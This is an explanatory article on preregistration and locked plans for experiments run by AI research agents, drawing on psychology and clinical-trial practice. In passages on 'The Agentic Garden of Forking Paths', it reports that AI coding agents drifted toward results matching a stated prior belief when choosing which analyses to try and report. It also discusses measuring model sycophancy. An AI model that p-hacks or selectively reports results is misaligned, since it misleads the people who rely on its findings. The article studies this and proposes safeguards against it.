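# Preregistration and locked specifications for experiments run by AI

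## What is fixed before an experiment, and what that is meant to secure

Preregistration is the practice of recording a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis in a dated document before anyone can know the results. Clinical researchers have long registered their trial protocols. Psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s, after many published findings in their field failed to replicate, and some journals now review the plan before the study runs, a format known as Registered Reports. People have recently begun applying preregistration to research agents, which are AI systems that plan, code, run and report experiments with little step-by-step direction. These agents make many small choices, some of which can decide the result. One proposal for keeping those choices with people is to write them into a locked specification, a preregistered plan that the party running the experiment cannot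 change unnoticed, or cannot change at all.

A simple example shows what can be fixed before an experiment. A person asks a research agent whether a new fine-tuning method makes a language model less sycophantic. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, typically by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. The agent has to turn this request into an experiment: fine-tune a model with the new method, get a second model for comparison, ask both the same questions, object to their answers, and count how often each model changes its answer. The agent then runs a significance test at the usual 5% level. If the method does nothing, the test will still show a drop in sycophancy one time in twenty.

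### What the agent has to choose

The primary metric is the one measurement, named in advance, that decides whether the hypothesis is supported. Researchers have not settled on one for sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed widely on which behaviours qualify. Two established benchmarks also give opposite results for Google's Gemini. It is the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which counts how many factual answers a model reverses when challenged, but the least on ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation in replies to personal questions. An agent that picks between these benchmarks is partly deciding what the person's question means.

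The wording of objections can change results even within one benchmark. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval's scripted objections, some of which name an answer while others only express doubt. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. SycEval had found that models give way more often to an objection made before they answer than to one made afterwards. When every objection named an answer, this finding reversed in three of the five conditions tested. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues also point out that a model which gives way on 20% of draws will seem never to give way if the experimenter records only its most likely reply.

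The baseline is the method or condition used for comparison, including how well it has been tuned. The agent might compare the new method with an older one at its default settings, or first tune the older one as thoroughly as the new one. Leaving the older method at its defaults makes the new one look better.

Exclusions are the questions or replies that the agent leaves out of the count, such as garbled answers or questions the model got wrong before any objection. They can change the size of a measured effect. Gupta and colleagues report that one prompt change had an effect of 14.3 points on a small model over the 42 questions the model answered correctly unaided, and 19.0 points over the 36 of those that a second model also got right.

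The agent must also say which checkpoint it will test and how many seeds it will use. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A seed is a number that sets the random elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples, and the agent repeats the run once for each seed. With only one seed, nobody can tell whether a good result came from the method or from chance.

The stopping rule states in advance when data collection or search will end. Without it, the agent can keep adding seeds until the test passes. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated a human researcher doing the same thing. The researcher starts with 10 people in each of two groups, tests again after adding one person to each group, and stops at a significant result or at 50 per group. When there is no real effect, the researcher still finds one 22% of the time.

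The last item to fix is the decision rule, which states in advance which results count as support, failure or no answer. In the sycophancy study, a fall of at least five points that passes the test might count as support, an estimate precise enough to rule out a five-point fall as failure, and anything else as no answer. Without the "no answer" category, it is easy to write up a noisy result as an encouraging trend.

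### Thirty-six paths

Suppose the agent settles the seeds and stopping rule properly but leaves only four choices open, each with a few options a competent researcher could defend.

| Choice | Defensible options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Swaps of a correct answer for the user's wrong one; matches with whatever the user claimed; a second model's rating of open-ended replies | 3 |
| Baseline tuning | Default settings; the same tuning effort as the new method | 2 |
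| Exclusions | Keep every question; keep only those both models first answered correctly | 2 |
| Checkpoint | The last; the one with the lowest validation error; one from midway | 3 |

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 paths from the same request to a result. If the method has no effect, the test on each path has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. If the 36 tests were also independent, the chance that at least one would falsely show an effect would be 1 − 0.95^36, or about 84%.

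The real figure is lower because the paths overlap. If the user always argues for a wrong answer, the first two metrics are identical whenever the agent keeps only questions that both models first got right, so six of the 36 paths duplicate six others. The rest share most of their data. Three independent tests would give a false positive about 14% of the time, but Simmons and colleagues found a rate of 9.5% when testing two measures correlated at 0.5, plus their average. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) found in *Big little lies* that a researcher free to choose among 10 uncorrelated outcomes reaches a false-positive rate of roughly 40%, and that the rate falls as the correlation rises. Larger samples did not lower the rate.

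On average, 1.8 of the 36 paths (5%) will pass by chance, however correlated they are. Correlation only concentrates the false alarms in fewer studies, so that many have none and a few have a lot.

### Flexibility and hindsight

Simmons and colleagues called the defensible choices that a study leaves open, any of which may change its result, researcher degrees of freedom. Their best-known demonstration used real participants, legitimate statistics and truthful reporting to reach the impossible result that undergraduates became nearly a year and a half younger after listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four". In simulations, combining four common freedoms (a choice of outcomes, a choice of sample size, an optional control variable and an optional third condition) raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 60.7%.

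P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. An agent that runs all 36 paths and writes up only the one that passed has p-hacked. Stefan and Schönbrodt distinguish this from hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing, in which the researcher changes the hypothesis to fit the finding instead of changing the analysis to support the hypothesis. An agent would be HARKing if it saw no overall change in sycophancy, noticed a fall on medical questions, and wrote an introduction that presented medical questions as its original focus. The fall might be real, but *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* explains that such evidence is often much weaker than it looks, because a reader has to weigh it against how broad the search was.

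An analysis is confirmatory if the researcher fixed it before seeing the results, and exploratory if seeing them shaped it. Both are necessary, and a single study can contain both. The harm comes from presenting exploratory work as confirmatory. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and concluded that most published comparisons of methods are essentially exploratory, even when they look like tests. The sycophancy study is a comparison of this kind. To make it confirmatory, someone would have to define "less sycophantic" and choose the models and questions beforehand, then test the claim on data other than those that suggested it.

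P-hacking does not require bad intent, and AI agents seem to do it without being instructed to. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI coding agents the same data and the same question, such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state. The agents' instructions differed only in a short paragraph stating a prior belief, and all of them were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap widened as they chose what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report. A smaller gap persisted after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. A request to test "our new method" may hint at a belief in a similar way, though much more faintly.

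### The price of another try

Human researchers have always had this freedom, but using it took effort. Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations assume that researchers don't automate the search with a script and know only a limited number of alternative analyses. Neither assumption holds for a research agent. Miao and colleagues report that each of their analyses, which fitted 100 models, took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so all 160 would cost roughly $270. In the sycophancy study, only the better-tuned baseline needs a new training run. An agent can try another checkpoint by running the questions on a saved copy, and another exclusion rule by recounting the results.

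Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments with AI systems as participants are risky because they are both cheap to run and flexible in design. Experiments on people also leave many choices open, but recruiting participants is slow and expensive. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test set and metric are fixed. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the pull of a previously mentioned number on a later estimate, and the results ranged from strong human-like anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse.

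Horton and other economists argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, it is hard to see what preregistering it would achieve. Vaccaro counters that low cost is the reason to preregister, because preregistration adds the friction that price used to provide.

The answer is right about the danger, but a dated document alone cannot supply that friction. It proves that the plan existed on a certain day, but someone could have run all 36 paths the evening before. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that preregistration protects a study because the data do not exist yet, whereas a researcher can rerun a released model at will. Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about it. When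 an agent runs the experiment, its log is another record of what was tried, provided that the agent cannot edit it.

### What a lock might secure

People want three different things from a locked plan: that a person, not the agent, made the decisions, that readers can trust the error rate, and that the record shows any departure from the plan. A plan can provide any one of these without the others.

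Take the error rate. It depends on when someone chose the path and not on who chose it. An agent that writes its own plan, commits to one of the 36 paths before seeing any result and then runs only that path has an honest 5% false-positive rate, although no person decided anything. There are also ways to keep several paths open:

- A multiplicity correction raises the bar according to how many tests the agent tried. The simplest version divides 5% by 36, so that each test has to pass at about 0.14%, and a real but modest effect may then go undetected.
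- A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable versions and reports the whole spread. Vaccaro suggests preregistering the full set, together with a rule for combining the results.
- Holdout data are data kept out of the search. The agent tries whatever it likes on the rest and gets one test on the holdout.

An accurate error rate accounts only for chance and does not protect against a bad metric. If SycEval's comparison had been preregistered with its original wording, the test would have been sound, but the quantity it measured would still have been muddled.

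A person can also make the decision without securing the error rate. They may look at results from all 36 paths, think hard about which metric best captures sycophancy, and then write the plan. Their judgement may be good, but the 5% error rate no longer holds because the results influenced their choice.

The record exists to make deviations visible. A deviation is any departure from the registered plan, disclosed or not. One common tool is a hash, a short code computed from a file. The code changes if the file changes, so anyone who noted it at the start can tell whether the plan is still the same. Another tool is a gate, a fixed check that a plan or claim must pass before the work goes on. But a deviation can be detected only if the plan rules something out. If the plan for the sycophancy study promises "a standard benchmark and a suitable baseline", all 36 paths comply with it. Waldron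 and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, warn that some formats allow flexibility back into studies that are still labeled confirmatory.

AsPredicted, the registration site that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) describe, asks eight questions, including ones about the main hypothesis, the key outcome and how to measure it, the exact analyses, the rules for exclusions and the sample size. These suit a psychology experiment, but baseline tuning and the choice of checkpoint would have to go under "anything else". Fixing only some choices may not be enough. When Miao and colleagues told all their agents in advance which quantity to estimate, similar gaps remained between agents with opposing beliefs.

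The person in the example will probably ask the agent to draft the plan, since that is quicker. If the person approves two pages of settings after a glance, the plan may stay locked and the error rate may be sound, but the agent has still chosen the metric, the baseline and the other settings. A line reading "baseline: default settings" doesn't show that there was another option. Careful reading may not help much. Reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training read summaries of 40 of the analyses from Miao and colleagues' experiment. The summaries covered the outcome, exclusions, controls and model, which is roughly what a plan contains. In 31 cases the majority found no major error, and the approved analyses included ones from both sides of each question.

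## Clinical trials: protocols, registration and planned adaptation

Medical researchers have used locked plans longer than anyone else. The people who run a drug trial often have a lot to gain from a good result, because the company may have spent years developing the drug and its own staff usually design the trial. Regulators, journals and statisticians have responded by having different people fix different parts of the plan at different times. The company normally cannot see which treatment is ahead during the trial.

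### Who fixes what, and when

Suppose a trial randomly assigns each patient to a new blood-pressure drug or a placebo. Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) and the lead doctors write a protocol setting out the trial's aim, methods, organisation and ethical safeguards, and an ethics committee reviews it.

*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that every protocol should cover. For an outcome such as lower blood pressure, the protocol has to give the measurement (systolic pressure), the form it takes (change since the start of the trial), the way to combine patients (the average) and the time point (week 12). In the sycophancy study, a matching entry might be the share of correct answers that the model swaps for the user's wrong one, as a difference from the comparison model, averaged over all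 questions, at the last checkpoint. The companion guide, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, reports that protocols vary in completeness and that researchers often overlook key elements.

The sponsor also enters the trial in a public registry. The best known, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew out of a 1997 US law. Each dated entry lists the primary and secondary outcomes, and earlier versions stay visible if the sponsor edits it. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has considered only registered trials for publication.

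The protocol outlines the main analysis, but the full detail usually goes into a separate statistical analysis plan. The rules for this plan come from ICH E9, a 1998 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, where drug regulators and companies agree common standards. Statisticians may revise the plan after looking at blinded data, which do not show which patient received which treatment. They can see how many patients dropped out and how much the readings vary, but not whether the drug works. They have to finish the plan before anyone breaks the blind, and record both dates.

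This lock comes later than most preregistrations, but it still keeps the results from influencing the plan. An agent-run study could do the same. Before settling the exclusions in the sycophancy study, a person could read both models' replies with the model names hidden and decide what counts as garbled, without knowing which model the rule would help.

A 2019 addendum, E9(R1), deals with a vaguer kind of freedom. Suppose a third of the patients stop taking the drug because of side effects. The statisticians could use those patients' later readings anyway, estimate what the readings would have been had the patients continued, or count stopping as a failure. Each choice is defensible, but each answers a different question. The addendum requires the sponsor to choose the question first, in the form of an estimand, an exact description of the treatment effect that the trial is meant to estimate.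 An estimand has five parts:

- the treatments under comparison
- the patients the answer applies to
- the outcome for each patient
- the handling of events such as stopping the drug
- the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages

Miao and colleagues found that naming the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, does not determine how to estimate it. The sponsor therefore also has to name one main analysis for each estimand, plus further analyses that test the main analysis's assumptions.

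A sponsor can still change an outcome or extend the follow-up by writing a dated amendment to the protocol. Under CONSORT, the reporting standard that hundreds of medical journals endorse, the published article must then report and explain any change to the outcomes made after the trial began.

The last party is the independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the sponsor. During the trial, its members can see the results by treatment group, which the sponsor and the trial's doctors cannot. They watch for harm and can recommend stopping the trial early.

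### Looking before the end

The committee has a good reason to look early. If a heart drug is saving lives, running the trial to its planned end means withholding the drug from half the patients for longer than necessary. But every look is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the committee runs the usual 5% test after each fifth of the patients and stops at the first significant result. If the drug does nothing, the committee will still declare success about 14% of the time. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes all the earlier patients. With ten looks the rate reaches about 19%, not far below the 22% in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues.

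Statisticians solved this in the 1970s with the group sequential design, in which the number of looks is fixed and each one has a stricter threshold. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that every look should use the same threshold. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the threshold should start out extremely strict and relax as patients accumulate. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the result has to fall below these p-values:

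| Look | Share of patients | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.58% | 2.26% |
| 5 | 100% | 1.58% | 4.13% |

The thresholds apply to the z-value, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5% level requires a z-value above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the drug does nothing, the z-values at looks *j* and *k* (with *j* the earlier) have a correlation of √(*j*/*k*), which is enough to calculate the chance that at least one of the five will cross a given set of thresholds. Pocock's threshold is 2.41 at every look, which makes that chance 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold is 2.04 × √(5/*k*) at look *k*, which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last.

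The two rules can give different results for the same trial. A p-value of 1% at the second look ends a Pocock trial with a success, while an O'Brien-Fleming trial continues. A p-value of 3% at the end is a success under O'Brien-Fleming and a failure under Pocock. Somebody who chose the rule after seeing the data could get either result, so the protocol has to specify the rule. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a five-look Pocock trial needs a planned enrollment about 21% larger than a trial with one final test, and an O'Brien-Fleming trial about 3% larger. Pocock trials are more likely to stop early if the effect is large, but most sponsors prefer O'Brien-Fleming's final threshold, which is close to the ordinary 5%.

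Committees cannot always meet when exactly 40% of the patients have finished. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced a method that does not need a fixed schedule. The sponsor draws a curve in advance that shows how much of the 5% chance of a false alarm the trial may have used at each stage, from zero at the start to the full 5% at the end. At each look, the statisticians set the threshold so that the total chance up to that point matches the curve.

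With a straight-line curve, a look at 20% of the patients can spend 1%. If the meeting slips until 30% have finished, it can spend 1.5%. After a first look at 20% that finds nothing, a look at 40% has another 1% to spend, and its threshold is slightly looser than 1%, because some of the chance results that would cross it would already have crossed at the first look. The committee can change the dates and even the number of meetings. However, it can't call an extra meeting because the results look promising, since the calculation assumes that the timing of the looks does not depend on the data. (CONFIRM, a system that appears later among the cases, uses e-values, a different measure of evidence that permits a look at any moment.)

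An agent could follow this scheme when it trains seeds for the sycophancy study. It would train them in up to five batches and stop early only if the result crossed the threshold for that batch, instead of adding seeds until the test passes.

Early stopping has drawbacks that the threshold does not remove. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft ICH guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has released for comment, warns that trials which stop early for success tend to overstate the effect, because they stop when the data happen to be extreme. It recommends that sponsors correct the estimate for this. A short trial also provides less information about side effects, which can rule out early looks for a vaccine or a drug that people will take for years.

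For stopping because the drug seems useless, which trialists call stopping for futility, the guidance instead recommends a rule that the committee is free to ignore. Stopping for futility cannot produce a false success, so a committee that continues despite the rule does not push the false-positive rate above its planned limit, provided that nobody loosened the success thresholds to account for the planned stops. Some sponsors have proposed loosening them, which makes the futility rule binding. If the committee then overrides the rule, the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within the limit.

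### Changes written in advance

A fixed plan can also fail because it relies on a wrong guess. The sponsor has to choose the number of patients before it knows how much their readings will vary, so the trial may be too small to detect a real effect. An adaptive design allows changes during the trial, but only those that the protocol describes before the trial begins. Under the E20 draft, a change that the monitoring committee proposes after an unexpected result does not count as part of an adaptive design, even if the change is sensible.

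Early stopping is the simplest adaptation. Others change the sample size, drop one of several treatments, narrow the trial to the patients who seem to benefit, or change the share of new patients assigned to each group. Each adaptation needs its own statistical methods. If the sponsor enlarges the trial based on the effect seen so far and then runs an ordinary test, the false-positive rate can more than double. If the committee keeps whichever of several treatments looks best halfway through, the final estimate for that treatment will on average be too high. An agent introduces the same bias when it keeps the best of several checkpoints and reports that checkpoint's score on the questions used to choose it.

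Under the guidance, the requirements for changing a trial's sample size depend on what the decision-maker has seen. If the change depends only on how much the measurements vary, statisticians can estimate that from blinded data, and in some simple trials the ordinary statistical test remains valid. If the change depends on the observed treatment effect, they need a special test and an independent committee.

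How strictly the committee must follow the written rule also depends on the statistical method. The drafters describe a trial of two doses in which the rule is to keep the more effective one at the halfway point. At that point the doses work equally well, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A committee that followed the rule exactly might keep the wrong dose. The drafters therefore generally recommend methods that stay valid if the committee departs from its rule, and a plan that lists the reasons it might do so. Some methods are valid only if the committee follows the rule exactly, and a protocol that uses one has to stress this.

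This distinction is useful when writing a plan for an agent. Suppose the plan for the sycophancy study lets the agent drop one of two training recipes halfway through. If the final test accounts for either choice, a person can step in and drop a recipe that produces garbled text, and the test's error rate still holds. If the test assumes that the agent always drops the lower-scoring recipe, overriding that rule even once, for a good reason, invalidates the error rate.

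The ICH E20 guideline advises sponsors to limit the number and complexity of changes in a confirmatory trial, and not to use an adaptive trial as a substitute for earlier studies that compare a range of doses. Sponsors should also justify the design against alternatives, including a fixed one. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies and industry groups objected that this takes more effort than justifying a conventional trial. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* also includes requests for more examples and for explicit recognition of newer designs, such as platform trials, which test several treatments under one continuing protocol. The guideline still appears to be a draft, since *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's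 account of the June 2026 assembly, lists only an annex on good clinical practice as newly final. The next assembly is in November 2026.

### Who may see the interim results

Early looks and adaptations require people to see the results by treatment group while the trial is running. According to the E20 draft, they should generally have no conflict of interest, no other role in the trial and no position with the sponsor. Even without fraud, doctors who hear that an early result is weak may enrol fewer patients or a different kind of patient, and patients already in the trial may drop out. No statistical method can correct for these changes, because nobody knows exactly what they were.

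A decision made partway through a trial can itself reveal the results so far. If the protocol gives a formula for calculating a new sample size from the effect seen so far, anyone who knows the formula and the new sample size can work out the effect. The drafters suggest allowing only a few possible sample sizes, so that many different results lead to the same change, and keeping the details in a confidential document.

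A research agent normally works without such separation. It writes the training code, reads the score after each run and decides what to try next. It has no financial stake in the method, but instructions to improve it may sway its analysis, just as stated beliefs swayed analysis in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. The equivalent of a monitoring committee would be a separate program or person that holds the test scores, applies the stopping rule and tells the agent only whether to continue. The agent would still learn a little from each message. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, for instance, a message to continue after the fourth look means that the p-value is above 2.26%. But the agent could not see which test questions its model got wrong and tune the method to them.

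### Results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that publicly committing to outcomes changes trial results. It covers the 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012, and recalculates each trial's result on its primary outcome. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit (57%), compared with two of the 25 published in 2000 or later (8%). Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, and none of the earlier ones.

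Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been about as high as in the earlier trials. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not identify a primary outcome.

The authors considered several other explanations:

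- **Tougher comparisons.** The later trials might have tested drugs against good existing treatments instead of placebos. They did not: 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- **Industry money.** Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, but this should have pushed the results towards success.
- **Fewer good new drugs.** Approvals of new heart drugs have declined since about 1998. However, nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.
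- **Better ordinary care.** As routine treatment improves, any addition to it has less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the decline.
- **Closer supervision.** The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The list of outcomes suggests another explanation for the decline. Ten of the 17 early successes were on indirect measures such as artery width, blood pressure or weight, and only seven were on events such as strokes, heart attacks or deaths. Indirect measures are easier to change, and only four of the 25 later trials used one as the primary outcome. This doesn't account for the whole decline, because even among the trials that counted events, about seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

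Timing is a bigger problem for crediting preregistration with the decline. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so most of the registry entries are very unlikely to have come before the trial began. They could have stopped investigators from switching outcomes in the write-up, but they are not evidence about plans registered before any data existed. And because every trial in the later period was registered and none in the earlier period was, the comparison cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, and with 55 trials they are right not to.

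Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 of them in various fields, and 33 (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The comparison is loose, but against that rate the early heart trials look unusually successful and the later ones unusually unsuccessful, so some of the gap between them may be chance.

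### Registered outcomes that nobody checked

Registration makes an undeclared change detectable, but someone still has to compare the article with the registry entry. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT. For each trial, one researcher listed the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began, or from a registry entry if no such protocol could be found, and then searched the article and its appendices for each outcome. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. If the authors had openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

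The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without stating that these were new. Authors declared only about 14% of their additions. At least one discrepancy that broke the CONSORT rules appeared in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). These discrepancies ranged from a missing secondary outcome to a demoted primary one, so 87% is not the share of trials with wrong conclusions. A planned primary outcome was missing in 19% of trials. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives or effects on patients, but they cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined the direction of such switches. In half the trials, the switch favoured significant results.

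The team then wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials, always within the deadline for letters. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one trial. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the 31 they received.

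The journals' replies show why their endorsement of CONSORT had so little effect. The *New England Journal* told the team that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. *JAMA* considered errors in registry entries a matter for the registries. Both journals cited lack of space, although the papers they published had included unplanned outcomes. *The Lancet* left it to the trials' authors to respond.

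The editors of *Annals* made the more serious argument that planned outcomes and methods sometimes turn out to be poor ones, and wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also considered registry entries often outdated or vague. Both points are fair, but Goldacre and colleagues had asked authors to declare changes to a plan, which takes one sentence, and not to stick to a bad one. Journals are also partly responsible for the poor state of the registries, since a sponsor has little reason to keep an entry accurate if no editor reads it. One *Annals* trial had three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

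The sample was small and covered only prestigious journals, and editors may have treated a campaign of similar letters differently from a single complaint. The checking seems reliable, because trial authors and editors had strong reason to look for mistakes in the published coding sheets, and the team acknowledged two among 756 discrepancies.

The COMPare team took between one and seven hours to check each trial, and this workload, along with the rejections, led it to drop its plans to continue. Comparing a study with its plan should take much less work when an agent runs the study, because software can read both the plan and the log of the agent's actions. The log can also show which outcomes were measured but never mentioned anywhere, which the COMPare team could not see. But software can only check a study against a plan that is specific enough for a deviation to be clear, and the team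 found a protocol dated before the trial for just 29 of the 67.

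## Registered Reports in psychology and their trial in machine learning

Goldacre and colleagues had to compare articles with plans themselves because the journals considered that someone else's responsibility. With a Registered Report, the journal decides from the plan alone whether to publish, and later asks reviewers to compare the finished paper with that plan. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version from 1976 to 1992, almost unnoticed. The current format began in 2013, with *Cortex* among the first journals to offer it. Over 300 journals have now adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists.

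### From plan to paper

Suppose the person with the sycophancy question sends the study to one of these journals. At stage 1, they submit what would normally be the first half of a paper: the question, hypothesis, methods, analysis plan and any pilot data. Reviewers ask whether the plan can answer the question and whether it leaves choices open. They might ask why the older method stays at its default settings, or what the researcher will conclude if sycophancy falls by two points instead of five. Some journals also require a statistical power of 90%, which means the sample must be large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect.

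If the revised plan satisfies the reviewers, the editor grants in-principle acceptance. This is a promise to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. The authors then usually deposit the plan in a registry, either publicly or under an embargo, and run the study. Any later changes to the plan must be minor and have the editor's approval.

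At stage 2, the authors add the results and a discussion to the same manuscript and resubmit it. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the conclusions follow from the results. The authors may add exploratory analyses if they label them as exploratory. The editor cannot reject the paper for a disappointing result, or for a design flaw that everyone missed at stage 1.

The editor can reject a study that fails a quality check, as long as the check was in the plan and does not depend on the main result. In the sycophancy study, the authors could include a model they had trained to agree with users. If that model did not score as sycophantic, the questions could hardly measure a subtler difference between the other two models.

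Stage 2 rejections are very rare. In early 2022 *Cortex* was rejecting about 10% of Registered Reports at stage 1 and none at stage 2, compared with about 90% of its ordinary submissions. Authors may be sticking to their plans, or editors may be reluctant to go back on a promise to publish.

When a researcher deposits a plan on a site like AsPredicted, nobody has to read it, and no journal has promised to publish the study. If the result is null, the researcher can leave the study unpublished, or write up whichever secondary finding looks best and hope that no reviewer opens the registration. In a Registered Report, reviewers have already approved the metric and the baseline, and a null result doesn't put publication at risk.

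Stage 1 review also makes it harder to register a study after running it. Authors must certify that they have not yet collected the data, and reviewers usually request changes that would make earlier data useless. These requests protect less against an agent that has already tried all 36 paths, because it has probably run the version the reviewers will ask for.

Readers could not always check the reviewers' work, because some journals did not require authors to make the accepted plan public. Hardwicke and colleagues reported in 2018 that only half of the 70 journals then offering Registered Reports had this requirement. By early 2022, 87% of journals with published policies did.

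### Positive results with and without a plan

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for the format. It compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results were positive in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

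The 96% is higher than one would expect if researchers published everything they ran. Suppose that a share *t* of the hypotheses are true, that each study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, and that a false hypothesis passes the test 5% of the time. The share of positive results would then be 0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*), which is only 80% even if every hypothesis is true. To reach 96%, psychologists would need at least 96% power even if they tested only true hypotheses, and many of their studies are too small for that. The 44% is much less surprising. At 90% power, one would expect it if a little under half of the hypotheses were true.

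So authors or journals were almost certainly filtering the ordinary papers somehow. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports reduce publication bias, the false-positive rate or both. But the gap of 52 points does not measure the effect of the format, because the two groups of papers differ in other ways:

- About half of the hypotheses in published Registered Reports come from replications, and people often replicate findings that they doubt.
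- Authors who know the journal will publish any result may choose riskier hypotheses.
- Researchers who volunteer for the format may be more careful than average whatever they write.
- The ordinary papers all contained the phrase "test the hypothesis", which may not be typical, and the coders counted partial support as positive.

Preregistered studies may produce fewer significant results because they test riskier hypotheses, but this is less of a concern in parapsychology. *Study preregistration*, an analysis of an early scheme in that field, reports significant results for 16% of hypotheses in preregistered studies and 47% in the others. If telepathy does not exist, riskier hypotheses about it are no more likely to be false than safer ones, so they can't explain the gap. Careful researchers may still have been more likely to register, which could explain some of it.

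Registered Reports combine a locked plan with review and a promise to publish, so these comparisons do not show what the plan does by itself. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, excluded Registered Reports and compared 193 studies that had a plan deposited in the ordinary way with 193 that had no plan, matching papers from the same year with similar reference lists. The share of positive results was practically identical, at 69% with a plan and 68% without. Effect sizes were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36, as correlations), but the difference was not significant. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 people against 116), and more of them included a calculation of the sample size needed.

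Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistrations, and their gaps fall in between.

| Comparison | Studies with a plan | Positive, with plan | Positive, without | What the coders counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% | The first hypothesis |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% | The first result on the main question |
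| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% | Every formally stated hypothesis |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistrations | 69% | 68% | Registered hypotheses, or nearly every test if there was no plan |

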